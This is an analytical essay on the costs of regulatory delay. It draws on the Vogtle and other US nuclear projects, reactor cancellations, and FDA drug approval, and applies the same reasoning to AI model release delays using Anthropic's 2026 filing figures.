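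The licence was much less successful at settling the design in advance. By August 2023, the NRC had completed 195 requests to amend the two units' licences, about one every three weeks since it issued them. Of these, 104 included an exemption from the top level of the certified design. The required checks also needed revision. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the manager in charge of the checks, reports that Unit 3 started with 875 and ended with 398. Some had vague terms or needlessly strict pass marks, and the NRC and the company spent extra time agreeing on what they meant.

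### Who delayed Vogtle

Unit 3 opened 87 months late. In 2011, before the NRC had issued the licence, Georgia Power reported a five-month delay from problems with design approval and licensing, according to NC WARN's *Electric customers beware* (2011), a statement by opponents of the project. This is the clearest figure for the regulator's share of the delay, and it is about 6 per cent of the total. The NRC was not solely responsible for those five months, since Westinghouse was still revising the AP1000.

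Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay during construction. Their best evidence is that it almost always decided on amendments by the date the company requested. But the average review had grown from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, before managers set targets to speed up reviews. A company that expects to wait eight months will request a date eight months away and plan its work around it, so the NRC can meet every requested date and still slow the project down. The conclusion also deserves some caution because the NRC was judging itself, though the monitors hired by the state also put most of their blame on the builders.

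The new dates the state approved in January 2018 already included about 67 of the 87 months of delay. The Vogtle Monitoring Group did not evaluate management in the years before that approval, so its report does not divide those 67 months between an unfinished design and poor construction. The report does describe engineering as still in progress when Westinghouse went bankrupt, five years after the NRC had licensed the plant. The group also suspects that Westinghouse kept poor quality records and neglected equipment in storage.

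Vogtle also lost the savings that a standard design was supposed to bring. Companies had applied to build 14 AP1000s at seven sites, and early estimates were based on these plants sharing the costs of engineering and of a factory for large prefabricated sections. By the end of July 2017, every other project, including Summer, had been suspended, withdrawn or cancelled, which left Vogtle's two units to cover those costs alone.

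The Vogtle Monitoring Group blames Southern Nuclear for nearly all of the roughly $4 billion added to the $17.1 billion budget after the takeover. Managers were trying to meet deadlines they could not meet. To start testing early, for example, crews pulled single cables to particular components instead of installing them in bulk. When they pulled the rest later, they often damaged the first ones and had to redo the work.

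Other mistakes were more ordinary. ENR's *Vogtle monitors nuke project may not complete until 2024* reports that repairs to badly installed cable supports helped delay Unit 3. Thousands of inspection records were also incomplete, and one monitor thought this had added several months and about $500 million to the project, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The builders needed these records to prove that the plant met federal safety rules, but they let the backlog grow.

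Bad management explains the extra cost of those years better than it explains the missed dates. In 2018 the monitors said that March 2023 and March 2024 were more realistic opening dates, and the two units missed those by four months and one month. Most of the final 20-month delay at Unit 3 therefore came from a schedule that the monitors never believed.

There may never be an official ruling on who was at fault. Albany CEO's *PSC’s Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement* (2023) reports that Georgia Power agreed in a proposed settlement to recover only $7.562 billion of the $10.188 billion it expected to spend on construction. Given that concession, the monitors saw no need to call specific decisions imprudent.

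Unit 4 did benefit from being second. One of its main functional tests took 42 days, about a third of the time needed at Unit 3, according to The Current's *Sparks fly at hearing on Georgia Power project* (2023). NRC inspectors spent 29 per cent more hours than planned on the required checks at Unit 3 and 32 per cent fewer at Unit 4. Both the builders and the regulator seem to have learned from the first unit, but no third unit was under way where they could apply those lessons.

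### The EPR in France

France's EPR, a large new reactor design, ran into similar trouble under a different licensing system, so American licensing cannot explain its delays and cost overruns. Flamanville 3 got its construction approval quickly, and the state utility EDF had decades of experience with standard plants. The estimated cost still rose from about €3 billion to €8.5 billion by 2012, and the reactor reached the grid in December 2024, twelve years late.

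The United States and France had built few or no reactors for a long time before Vogtle and Flamanville. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) says that such projects have had to rebuild their industries' supply chains. Some of their cost therefore comes from starting again, and a certified design cannot remove that cost if suppliers and crews no longer know how to build it.

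## What a month of delay costs

Delay is expensive even when the plant's design doesn't change, because the builder borrows for years before the plant sells anything. The financing cost that builds up over those years is called interest during construction.

### Interest on an unfinished plant

Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of *C*, the company spends the money evenly over *T* years, and the lender charges a yearly rate *r*, compounded continuously. A dollar spent on the first day gathers interest for all *T* years, and a dollar spent on the last day gathers none. Adding up every dollar with its interest gives:

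Cost at completion = C × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

A $6 billion plant financed at 8 per cent costs about $7.7 billion if construction takes six years, and $10.1 billion if the same work takes twelve. Interest more than doubles, from $1.7 billion to $4.1 billion, because the company also owes interest on its unpaid interest.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate, and a state-owned utility can usually borrow more cheaply than a private one.

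| Interest rate | Cost after 6 years | Cost after 12 years | Cost of the extra 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 8% | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 12% | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | $4.6 billion |

A six-year delay costs about seven times as much when a project is financed at 12 per cent interest as at 3 per cent. A country with cheap public finance can therefore tolerate regulatory delays that would ruin a private builder.

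As with the chemical plant, a delay costs more the later it comes. For the six-year plant at 8 per cent interest, if the company has spent $100 million on land and drawings, a month's delay before construction adds about $1 million to the bill by opening day. A complete stop for a month halfway through construction adds $29 million. A month's delay after the plant is finished adds $51 million, because the company is then paying interest on the full cost of the plant. These figures cover only interest. A real stoppage would cost more, since the company would have to keep paying guards, engineers and probably some idle crews.

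### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay to a 1,100-megawatt reactor due to open in 1987 would cost $8.9 million before the construction permit and $10.6 million during construction. An 18-month delay would add about 7 per cent to the cost of the reactor's electricity.

The two monthly figures are surprisingly close, given how much cheaper an early delay should be. The breakdown explains why.

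| Cost of one month's delay | Before the permit | During construction |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement electricity | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Inflation in the remaining work | $6.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Interest on money already spent | $0.25 million | $5.4 million |
| Total | $8.9 million | $10.6 million |

Interest is more than twenty times higher during construction, as expected from the formula. Inflation adds more at the start, when the company still has nearly all its materials and labour to buy. But Ehrlich pointed out that customers would also pay for the electricity in inflated dollars, so the inflation cost need not be a real loss. Excluding inflation, a month of delay costs about $2.8 million before the permit and $7.9 million afterwards.

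Even the second figure is probably too high in real terms. Ehrlich assumed 9 per cent interest and 7 per cent inflation, which leaves a real interest rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, interest during construction falls to about $1.2 million a month, and replacement electricity becomes the largest cost in both phases.

The replacement figure is uncertain. Ehrlich assumed that the utility would keep an old oil-burning plant running past its normal life, at three times the usual maintenance cost, while oil prices rose 2 per cent a year faster than inflation. Under other assumptions, he calculated a cost of between zero and $8 million a month. The estimate is more useful for showing which costs depend on timing than for its totals.

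The utility did not necessarily bear these costs. Interest was tax-deductible, so each dollar of it cost the utility only 52 cents. Some states also let utilities charge customers for plants still under construction. Missouri's voters banned this in 1976, and Union Electric then deferred its two Callaway reactors.

### The Imperial College study

*Better late than never, but never late is better* (Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) examined light-water nuclear reactors, the most common type, from 1955 to 2016. About three-quarters of the newest group had significant delays. Delays have accounted for 18 per cent of costs since 2010, according to *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever*, a summary by Dunning from Imperial College London.

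That share is plausible. At 8 per cent interest, the formula gives the same result for a plant that was supposed to take five years and took nine and a half. But the study used an average financing rate, even though some plants belonged to governments that could borrow cheaply and others to private companies that could not. The true share must vary a lot between plants.

The 18 per cent covers delays from every cause, including the late rule changes and bad management that held up American plants. Joana Portugal-Pereira, the lead author, said safety and regulation have a large effect on recent projects, especially since the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The study gives no figure for how much of the 18 per cent is due to safety and regulation.

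### Why a late AI model loses more than interest

A reactor that opens late can still run for its full working life. Its owner receives the revenue later, and the main cost of the wait is interest. An AI model has a much shorter life because better models soon replace it.

A developer has already paid for training by the time it ends. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, argued on Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that developers recover a significant part of this cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A delay therefore takes away some of the model's most profitable months.

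Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month at launch, and its revenue would halve every four months as better models appeared. It would earn about $5.8 billion over its lifetime. If a regulator delays the launch by a month while rivals carry on, the model enters a more competitive market and starts at about $840 million a month. Its revenue then halves every four months, as it would have without the delay.

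A delay of *d* months loses a fraction 1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*) of lifetime revenue, where *h* is the number of months revenue takes to halve. If we assume for this example that revenue halves every four months, a one-month delay loses 16 per cent of lifetime revenue, or about $920 million. Two months lose 29 per cent, and four months lose half.

An early review helps an AI developer less than it helps a reactor builder. A month lost before training still delays the release by a month, unless the developer can make up the time. But waiting at that stage has some advantages over waiting with a finished model, which gets older in the meantime. The developer can improve the design and use its computers for something else.

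### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic published its first detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its planned share sale. In the first half of the year it earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing bill paid for training, research and internal use, or about $1 billion a month that Anthropic has to recover through sales.

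Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partner fees. It therefore saves little when it loses a sale.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This is the best clue to how quickly a model's revenue fades, but it partly reflects the company's rapid growth, so it supports Ball less than it seems to. If a company's sales quadruple in six months, most of its revenue will come from recent models even if customers never abandon the old ones.

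A rough way to allow for growth is to assume that each new model starts with higher sales than the last, in line with the company's overall revenue. The table shows which halving times would then put 80 per cent of revenue in models up to six months old, and what a delay would cost a developer that waits alone.

| Company's growth per quarter | Revenue from a model halves every | Loss from one month | Loss from two months |
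|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 months | 23% | 41% |
| 33% | 4 months | 16% | 29% |
| 48% | 5 months | 13% | 24% |
| 88% | 12 months | 6% | 11% |

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That 47 per cent growth suggests a halving time of about five months. But revenue had more than doubled the quarter before, and average growth over the two quarters was about 89 per cent, which suggests a halving time of about a year. The four-month assumption is reasonable but possibly too short, and a month's delay might cost a developer 6 per cent of a model's revenue instead of 16.

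The loss to Anthropic may be smaller still. Some customers switch from one of its old models to a new one, so it keeps their money. Customers waiting for a delayed model may also keep paying for its predecessor.

Competition matters, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth in the third quarter largely to stronger models from OpenAI and others, although some people blame a seasonal dip. Revenue still grew by almost half during this slower period, so customers do not all leave as soon as a rival has a better model.

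### Bills that continue during the wait

An AI developer's computing bill is its closest equivalent to interest during construction. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. By the end of September, Anthropic's total commitments had reached about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

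*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for contracts it cannot cancel, whether or not it uses the computers. Many of its customers, however, can cut their spending at any time. The SpaceX deal is more flexible than some others because Anthropic can end it from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

During a delay, the company can still use these computers to serve older models or train new ones, whereas a finished reactor sits idle until it is licensed. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing than it can supply. Counting the whole $3.1 billion a month as a cost of the delay would therefore greatly exaggerate it. The danger is greater if a long delay reduces demand for everything the company sells, because it would still have to pay for capacity it had ordered expecting rapid growth.

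A government order can also do damage that outlasts the delay. After export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers in June 2026, the company warned investors that similar actions could seriously harm its reputation even if the government later reversed them (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Other companies may also become more cautious; Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in the same way.

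### When every developer waits

The 16 per cent loss in the illustration comes from rivals improving their models during the wait. If every developer has to wait a month, the delayed model faces the same competition at launch as it would have without the rule. Its revenue starts a month late but follows the original path. At 8 per cent interest, receiving the money a month late costs about 0.7 per cent of its value, so the loss falls from $920 million to about $38 million.

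Most real rules would fall in between, because they would not cover every competitor. If half of the decline in a model's revenue is caused by developers that do not have to wait, a month's delay costs about 8 per cent. If only a quarter is, it costs about 4 per cent. An American rule would therefore cost American developers more if Chinese models were good enough to win over their customers.

A waiting period can affect companies differently even if it is the same length for all of them. If the rule takes effect the day after one company releases a model, that company can sell its model while its rivals wait to release theirs.

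The difference between delaying alone and delaying with competitors helps explain Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is an exception.

Delaying all developers together protects them better than it protects their customers. When only one company is late, customers can often buy a similar model from a rival, which then gets much of the revenue the late company loses. A shared delay leaves customers with older models, much as Ehrlich's utility had to keep burning oil. Anyone who would have used the new model to find a software flaw or test a medical idea also has to wait, and that loss does not appear in the developers' accounts.

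A delay could also slow some safety work, even if a company's rivals are delayed too. Ball argues that developers need to see how large numbers of people use a model before they can make its safeguards both effective and convenient. Testing before release can find some problems, but a company can't get this evidence until it releases the model.

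## Cancelled projects and firms that never apply

A delay can cost so much that a company abandons its project. American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978 and cancelled 124 of them. Slower growth in electricity demand was probably the biggest cause, but licensing contributed to many of the cancellations, mainly by making reactors more expensive and their final cost harder to predict.

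### When to stop building

A company should finish a plant only if the finished plant will be worth more than the remaining cost. The money it has already spent should not affect the decision, because the company cannot get it back either way.

Suppose a utility budgets $4 billion for a reactor that it expects to be worth $5 billion. After the utility has spent half the money, the regulator orders changes that raise the cost of finishing from $2 billion to $3.5 billion. The utility also learns that electricity demand is growing more slowly than it forecast, which reduces the reactor's value to $3 billion.

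| | Cost to finish | Value when finished | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $2 billion | $5 billion | Finish |
| New rules only | $3.5 billion | $5 billion | Finish |
| Weaker demand only | $2 billion | $3 billion | Finish |
| Both | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | Abandon |

The utility should abandon the half-built reactor, although it would have completed construction if it had faced only the regulatory setback or only the fall in demand. Both setbacks therefore contributed to the cancellation.

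Time matters too. At 8 per cent interest, a two-year delay makes the finished reactor worth about 14 per cent less today.

Uncertainty can encourage a company to build or to wait, depending on where it comes from. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives an example of a project worth $2.8 million. The first phase costs $1 million and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, finishing takes another $4 million. A company that commits to finishing will spend $3 million on average, which is more than the project is worth. If it instead quits when the first phase is not enough, it gains $400,000 on average.

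Prices and regulations change whether or not a company builds, so it can wait to see how they change without spending anything. Suppose a project is worth $3.2 million and costs $3 million today, but next year the cost is equally likely to fall to $2 million or rise to $4 million. Building now earns $200,000. Waiting earns $600,000 on average, because the company builds only if the cost falls. Unpredictable rules can therefore stop a project even if they are as likely to lower its cost as to raise it.

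### What utilities cancelled

The table uses yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–71 | 138 | 0 |
| 1972–74 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–95 | 0 | 23 |

Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of the reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

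The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers the first 100 reactor cancellations, through the end of 1982. Utilities had applied for construction permits for 71 of these reactors. They had permission to start at least some site work on 30 and had begun building 18, none of which was more than about 30 per cent complete.

Together the 100 cancelled reactors had cost about $10 billion, nearly 7 per cent of what utilities spent on building power plants in those years. Most of the early cancellations were cheap because construction had not begun. Two reactors that the Washington Public Power Supply System cancelled in January 1982 had cost it $2.25 billion.

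Some later projects were much further along. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, another of the Washington system's reactors was 60 per cent complete when work stopped indefinitely. The Zimmer plant in Ohio was more than 90 per cent complete when its owners decided in 1984 to convert it to coal.

### Demand, money and regulation

The 1983 study took the reasons for the most expensive cancellations from state regulators' decisions, and the reasons for the rest from the utilities. Many utilities gave more than one reason.

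| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Slower expected growth in demand | 52 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Regulatory changes and uncertainty | 38 |
| Another source of power became cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused a certificate | 6 |

Until 1972, utilities in most regions expected peak demand to grow by 7 per cent a year or more, which would double it within about ten years. By 1982 their forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. At 3 per cent growth, demand takes about 23 years to double, so a utility could postpone a reactor for a decade or more and still meet demand.

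Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear plants but only 23,000 megawatts of coal, oil and gas plants. Weak demand does not explain this difference. Part of the difference is that reactors took longer to build, so utilities had to order them further ahead, when they knew less about future demand.

Reactors also needed more capital, at a time when utilities were struggling to raise it. The yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 13.4 per cent in 1980. By 1980, utility shares sold for about 70 per cent of the value of the assets behind them, so selling new shares to finance a reactor hurt existing shareholders.

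State regulators made this worse. They set electricity prices and were often slow to let utilities raise them when fuel and interest became more expensive. In many states, a utility could not charge customers for a reactor until it opened. The Energy Information Administration observed that it made no sense for a state to reject a reactor on the grounds that the utility lacked money, since the state could fix that by approving higher prices.

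No utility named federal regulation as its only reason for cancelling a reactor, but regulation can be decisive without being the only reason. In the example above, new rules alone would not have stopped the project, but the utility would have finished it without them. Regulation also contributed to some of the other reasons in the table, because rules that made reactors more expensive made them harder to finance and less competitive with coal. If regulation caused between a third and three-quarters of the rise in construction costs, as the earlier estimate suggests, it must have contributed to many cancellations that utilities attributed to financial problems.

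Other surveys found a similar mix of causes. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists demand, finance, and a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system. In S.M. Stoller Corp.'s *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions*, senior managers at utilities with about two-thirds of the country's nuclear commitments blamed finance, demand, licensing and construction delays, and hostile state governments.

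The best evidence that demand mattered most comes from *The Decision of Electric Utilities to Complete or Cancel Nuclear Reactors* (Wynne, 1985), because it does not depend on utilities' own explanations. Wynne statistically modelled which reactors utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 1983, and found that changes in demand drove cancellations. Wynne also found some evidence that utilities would have completed more reactors if the designs had been standardised.

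Wynne concluded that Three Mile Island discouraged new orders more than it encouraged cancellations. This makes sense, since a company that has spent nothing loses less by deciding not to build. But utilities had ordered only two reactors in 1978, so there were few new orders for the accident to discourage at the time.

### How much uncertainty could stop a reactor

Pindyck applied his model to the decisions utilities faced at the end of 1982. He assumed a finished reactor was worth $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The average reactor was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt and take ten years to build. He calculated the highest remaining cost at which a utility should keep building. The table uses his lower estimate of uncertainty about the construction work itself.

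| Yearly uncertainty from rules and input prices | Highest remaining cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | $1,609 per kilowatt |
| 7% | $1,260 per kilowatt |
| 20% | $871 per kilowatt |

With no uncertainty from rules or prices, the average reactor was worth starting. With 7 per cent uncertainty, a utility should have stopped an average reactor that was less than about 12 per cent complete. With 20 per cent uncertainty, it should have stopped one that was almost 40 per cent complete.

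Pindyck thought most of this uncertainty came from regulation, although he did not measure regulation's contribution separately. The 7 per cent figure is based on how much costs had varied around their rising trend. The 20 per cent figure assumes that utilities had expected costs to rise much more slowly than they did. The model also assumes that a utility can stop and restart work for free, which exaggerates the case for stopping. Even so, the lower figure is enough to turn the average new reactor from a good investment into a bad one. Regulation could therefore have prevented many projects even if regulators never refused a licence.

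### Who paid for the cancelled reactors

When a utility cancelled a reactor, its investors, its customers and taxpayers usually shared the loss. State regulators usually let the utility recover what it had spent by charging customers over several years, but without earning a return on it. The utility could also deduct the loss from its taxable income. The Energy Information Administration estimated that with recovery over ten years, the most common period, investors bore about 28 per cent of the loss, customers 30 per cent and taxpayers 43 per cent.

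This arrangement could encourage a utility to cancel a reactor too early. A struggling utility could begin collecting money from customers soon after cancelling, whereas an unfinished reactor might earn nothing for years. If the reactor was nearly finished, though, completing it was usually the quicker way to start earning a full return.

New York allowed full recovery of the costs of cancelled reactors, while Ohio and Oregon allowed none for some reactors. According to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* (2000), share prices showed that investors did not expect to get all their money back.

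Regulators could also stop a reactor by limiting what the utility could charge customers once the reactor was finished. In the example with new rules only, the reactor was worth $5 billion and needed another $3.5 billion to finish. If the state let the utility recover only $3 billion from customers, the utility would abandon a reactor that was worth finishing.

### Shoreham

Local opposition kept the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York, from opening even after it was finished. The Long Island Lighting Company planned it in 1965 and completed it in 1984, ten years late, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

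After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an approved emergency plan before it would license a reactor. State and county officials refused to help write one for Shoreham, arguing that Long Island's roads were too crowded for an evacuation (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that it could approve a utility's plan without local help, but by then the state was threatening to take over LILCO, Shoreham's owner.

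In February 1989 LILCO agreed to sell the $5.4 billion Shoreham plant to the state for $1, and the state agreed to dismantle it. The deal allowed LILCO to survive as a private company. Six weeks later the NRC granted the reactor a full-power licence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The reactor had run only in tests, never above 5 per cent power.

The NRC's rule on emergency plans gave local officials a way to block Shoreham, although the NRC itself did not refuse the plant a licence. LILCO's own delays gave them the chance, since the reactor would have opened five years before Three Mile Island if LILCO had finished it on time in 1974. Westfair Online reports that state regulators penalised LILCO $1.4 billion for defective construction and mismanagement.

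### Combined licences that nobody used

In the 2000s the federal government paid up to half the cost of seeking approval for companies that would try the combined licence (Vondracek, 2020, *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear*). Congress added tax credits and up to $2 billion to protect the first six reactors against some delays.

At one point the Department of Energy expected applications for 34 reactors. Companies applied to build 28, and the NRC approved 14 of them, at eight sites. Only the two at Vogtle have opened. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors, and nobody began building the other ten.

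Cheap natural gas was a large part of the reason. Gas plants that opened in 2023 cost an average of $898 per kilowatt to build, according to policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr.'s *Can America Build Nuclear Again? Part 2*. A company can open a gas plant two or three years after deciding to build it. Vogtle cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, including financing. Gas plants cost more to fuel, but a utility that builds one risks far less money. The trouble at Vogtle and Summer also frightened other utilities.

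An unused licence is not necessarily a failure, because a utility might reasonably pay for one in case gas becomes expensive, especially if the government covers half the cost. Pielke puts the NRC's fees for a combined licence at $50 million to $100 million, at most 1 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion plant.

Pielke also says that each extra year of review adds $700 million in financing costs to such a plant at 7 per cent interest. This is wrong because the company has not yet borrowed the $10 billion during the review. A year's interest on $100 million in fees is $7 million. A long review can still do much more damage than that if the market changes before the review ends, as happened with several of these projects.

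### V.C. Summer

The Summer nuclear project had its licence, so a lack of permission to build did not cause its cancellation. Construction began in 2013, and the project was badly late and over budget when Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The owners stopped work that July, after spending about $9 billion.

Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility with a 45 per cent share, had spent $4.7 billion and expected its total to reach $11.4 billion. Finishing would have cost it another $6.7 billion for about 1,000 megawatts, or $6,700 per kilowatt. That was several times the cost of building a gas plant from scratch, so stopping was defensible even after so much spending.

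The owners might have stopped sooner if they had been honest about the project. The former chief executive of SCANA, the other owner's parent company, went to prison for fraud after misleading people about the project's progress. State law also let SCANA's utility charge customers for the project during construction, which made it easier to continue.

Abandoned reactors can become valuable again. In 2025, with demand for electricity rising, Santee Cooper chose the investment company Brookfield to explore finishing them.

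### NuScale

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design certification. It applied at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023.

A group of Utah towns and other local utilities planned to build the first plant in Idaho. By January 2023 its estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of its electricity from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The group and NuScale cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had signed up to buy the power.

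Inflation and higher interest rates were major causes of the cancellation. Certification may have contributed by taking up years when borrowing cost less, but its last two and a half years were mostly legal procedure after the technical review had ended. The certified design also had 50-megawatt reactors, while the group wanted 77-megawatt reactors for the Idaho plant, and these needed another approval. NuScale got that approval in May 2025, a year and a half after losing its customer.

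### Companies that never apply

The count of abandoned projects depends on when a project enters the records. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists reactors by their application numbers, so it omits those cancelled before their owners applied, as 29 of the 100 in the 1983 study were. That study counted a reactor only after a utility had ordered its main equipment, and left out any that a utility had only announced. Global Energy Monitor's *US nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* tracks cancellations more broadly and counts 172,000 megawatts, more than all the capacity that is operating, retired or planned.

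None of these lists includes a reactor that a company considered privately and rejected. The company has no reason to publish its calculations, and it may not have made any if it already knew the process was too expensive. Counting refusals does not help much either. Federal regulators' objections to a site explain only three of the 100 cancellations in the 1983 study, but a strict regulator might refuse few applications because weak applicants stay away.

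Laws can also keep companies from applying. Pielke reports that sixteen states have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s. Some of these laws ban new plants, while others require voters' approval or progress on storing nuclear waste. The NRC's figures don't record when a company avoids a state because of these laws.

The cost of applying probably discourages small companies more than large ones, because small companies pay more for capital. Suppose an application costs $75 million, the review takes six years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the project will then be worth building. A company that needs an 8 per cent return should apply only if a successful project would earn it at least $238 million at the end of the review. A start-up whose investors demand 20 per cent would need $448 million, almost twice as much.

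NuScale could afford its application because Fluor, a large engineering company, backed it. Researchers can infer little from its certification about how many other designers could not find a backer. To estimate that number, they would need to compare how many companies enter the industry before and after a rule change, or in similar industries with different rules. Reactor applications are too rare for this to work well, and the market changed at the same time as the rules. Medical devices offer better evidence because companies submit far more applications for them.

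## Deadlines, fees and staff in drug and device approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs and many medical devices. It handles far more applications than the NRC, and Congress has deliberately changed how fast it reviews them. In 1962 Congress ended a rule that let companies sell a drug if the FDA did not object in time, and in 1992 it gave the FDA new deadlines and money for more reviewers. Approvals became much faster after 1992, but drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

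### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials, which the FDA can stop or change. The early trials are small and are mainly meant to find side effects, while the later ones are large enough to show whether the drug works. If the results are good, the company files a new drug application. FDA staff review the evidence, sometimes consult an outside committee, and settle what the label must include. After approval, the FDA can still add warnings, and a company may have to withdraw the drug.

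By the late 1970s, bringing a new compound to market generally took more than ten years. A ten-month review would be less than a tenth of that. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* attributes the high cost of researching a new drug largely to animal and human tests, and puts that cost at $138 million in the 1970s and $1.3 billion in 2005.

A month of review costs a company more than a month in the laboratory, because by the time of review the company has paid for its trials and its patent is running out. The FDA still affects the timetable mostly through the evidence it requires. Before 1962, human testing and review together took about two years on average.

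### New drugs after 1962

Under a 1938 law, companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The new rules required companies to prove that a drug also worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and barred the sale of a drug until the FDA approved it.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with active ingredients new to the market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug law, he built a model in which companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and fewer when many drugs are already available. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. He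 attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 drugs a year to the law.

Peltzman then found that the value of the useful drugs patients had lost was much larger than the money they had saved on useless ones. He put the net harm to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

The main criticism comes from Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman models the demand for drugs and attributes everything the model cannot explain to regulation, but other factors could have reduced supply. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious. Safety testing had also become more elaborate, and companies might have done more of it without being required to.

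A comparison with Britain answers part of this criticism. British companies could draw on the same science, and thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, so caution should have been at least as strong there. The United States introduced 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many as Britain in 1966–71. If it had kept its lead, it would have introduced roughly twice as many drugs as it did in the later period. The law therefore probably caused much of the decline.

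The FDA at first replied that the missing drugs were unimportant, but sales figures do not support this. Grabowski and colleagues report that drugs introduced in 1957–61 made up 20 per cent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5 per cent. The average new drug sold more than before, so the law may have discouraged small products most. But Peltzman found that expert panels had rated fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs ineffective even before 1962, which left few ineffective drugs for the law to remove.

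Peltzman's estimate covers the whole 1962 law, so it does not separate the drugs lost to slower reviews from those lost because companies had to run more trials. The article also leaves out safety, so the 5 to 10 per cent does not account for any disasters that the stricter rules prevented.

### Fees and deadlines after 1992

By the 1980s, drug companies and patients' groups were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve good drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between them, Congress and the FDA. Companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines.

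The FDA agreed to decide on nine out of ten applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or greatly improve on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months until Congress cut it to ten in 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But if it missed them too often, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff.

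Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months, to the user-fee law. Most of the law's effect came in its first five years, before Congress shortened the standard deadline.

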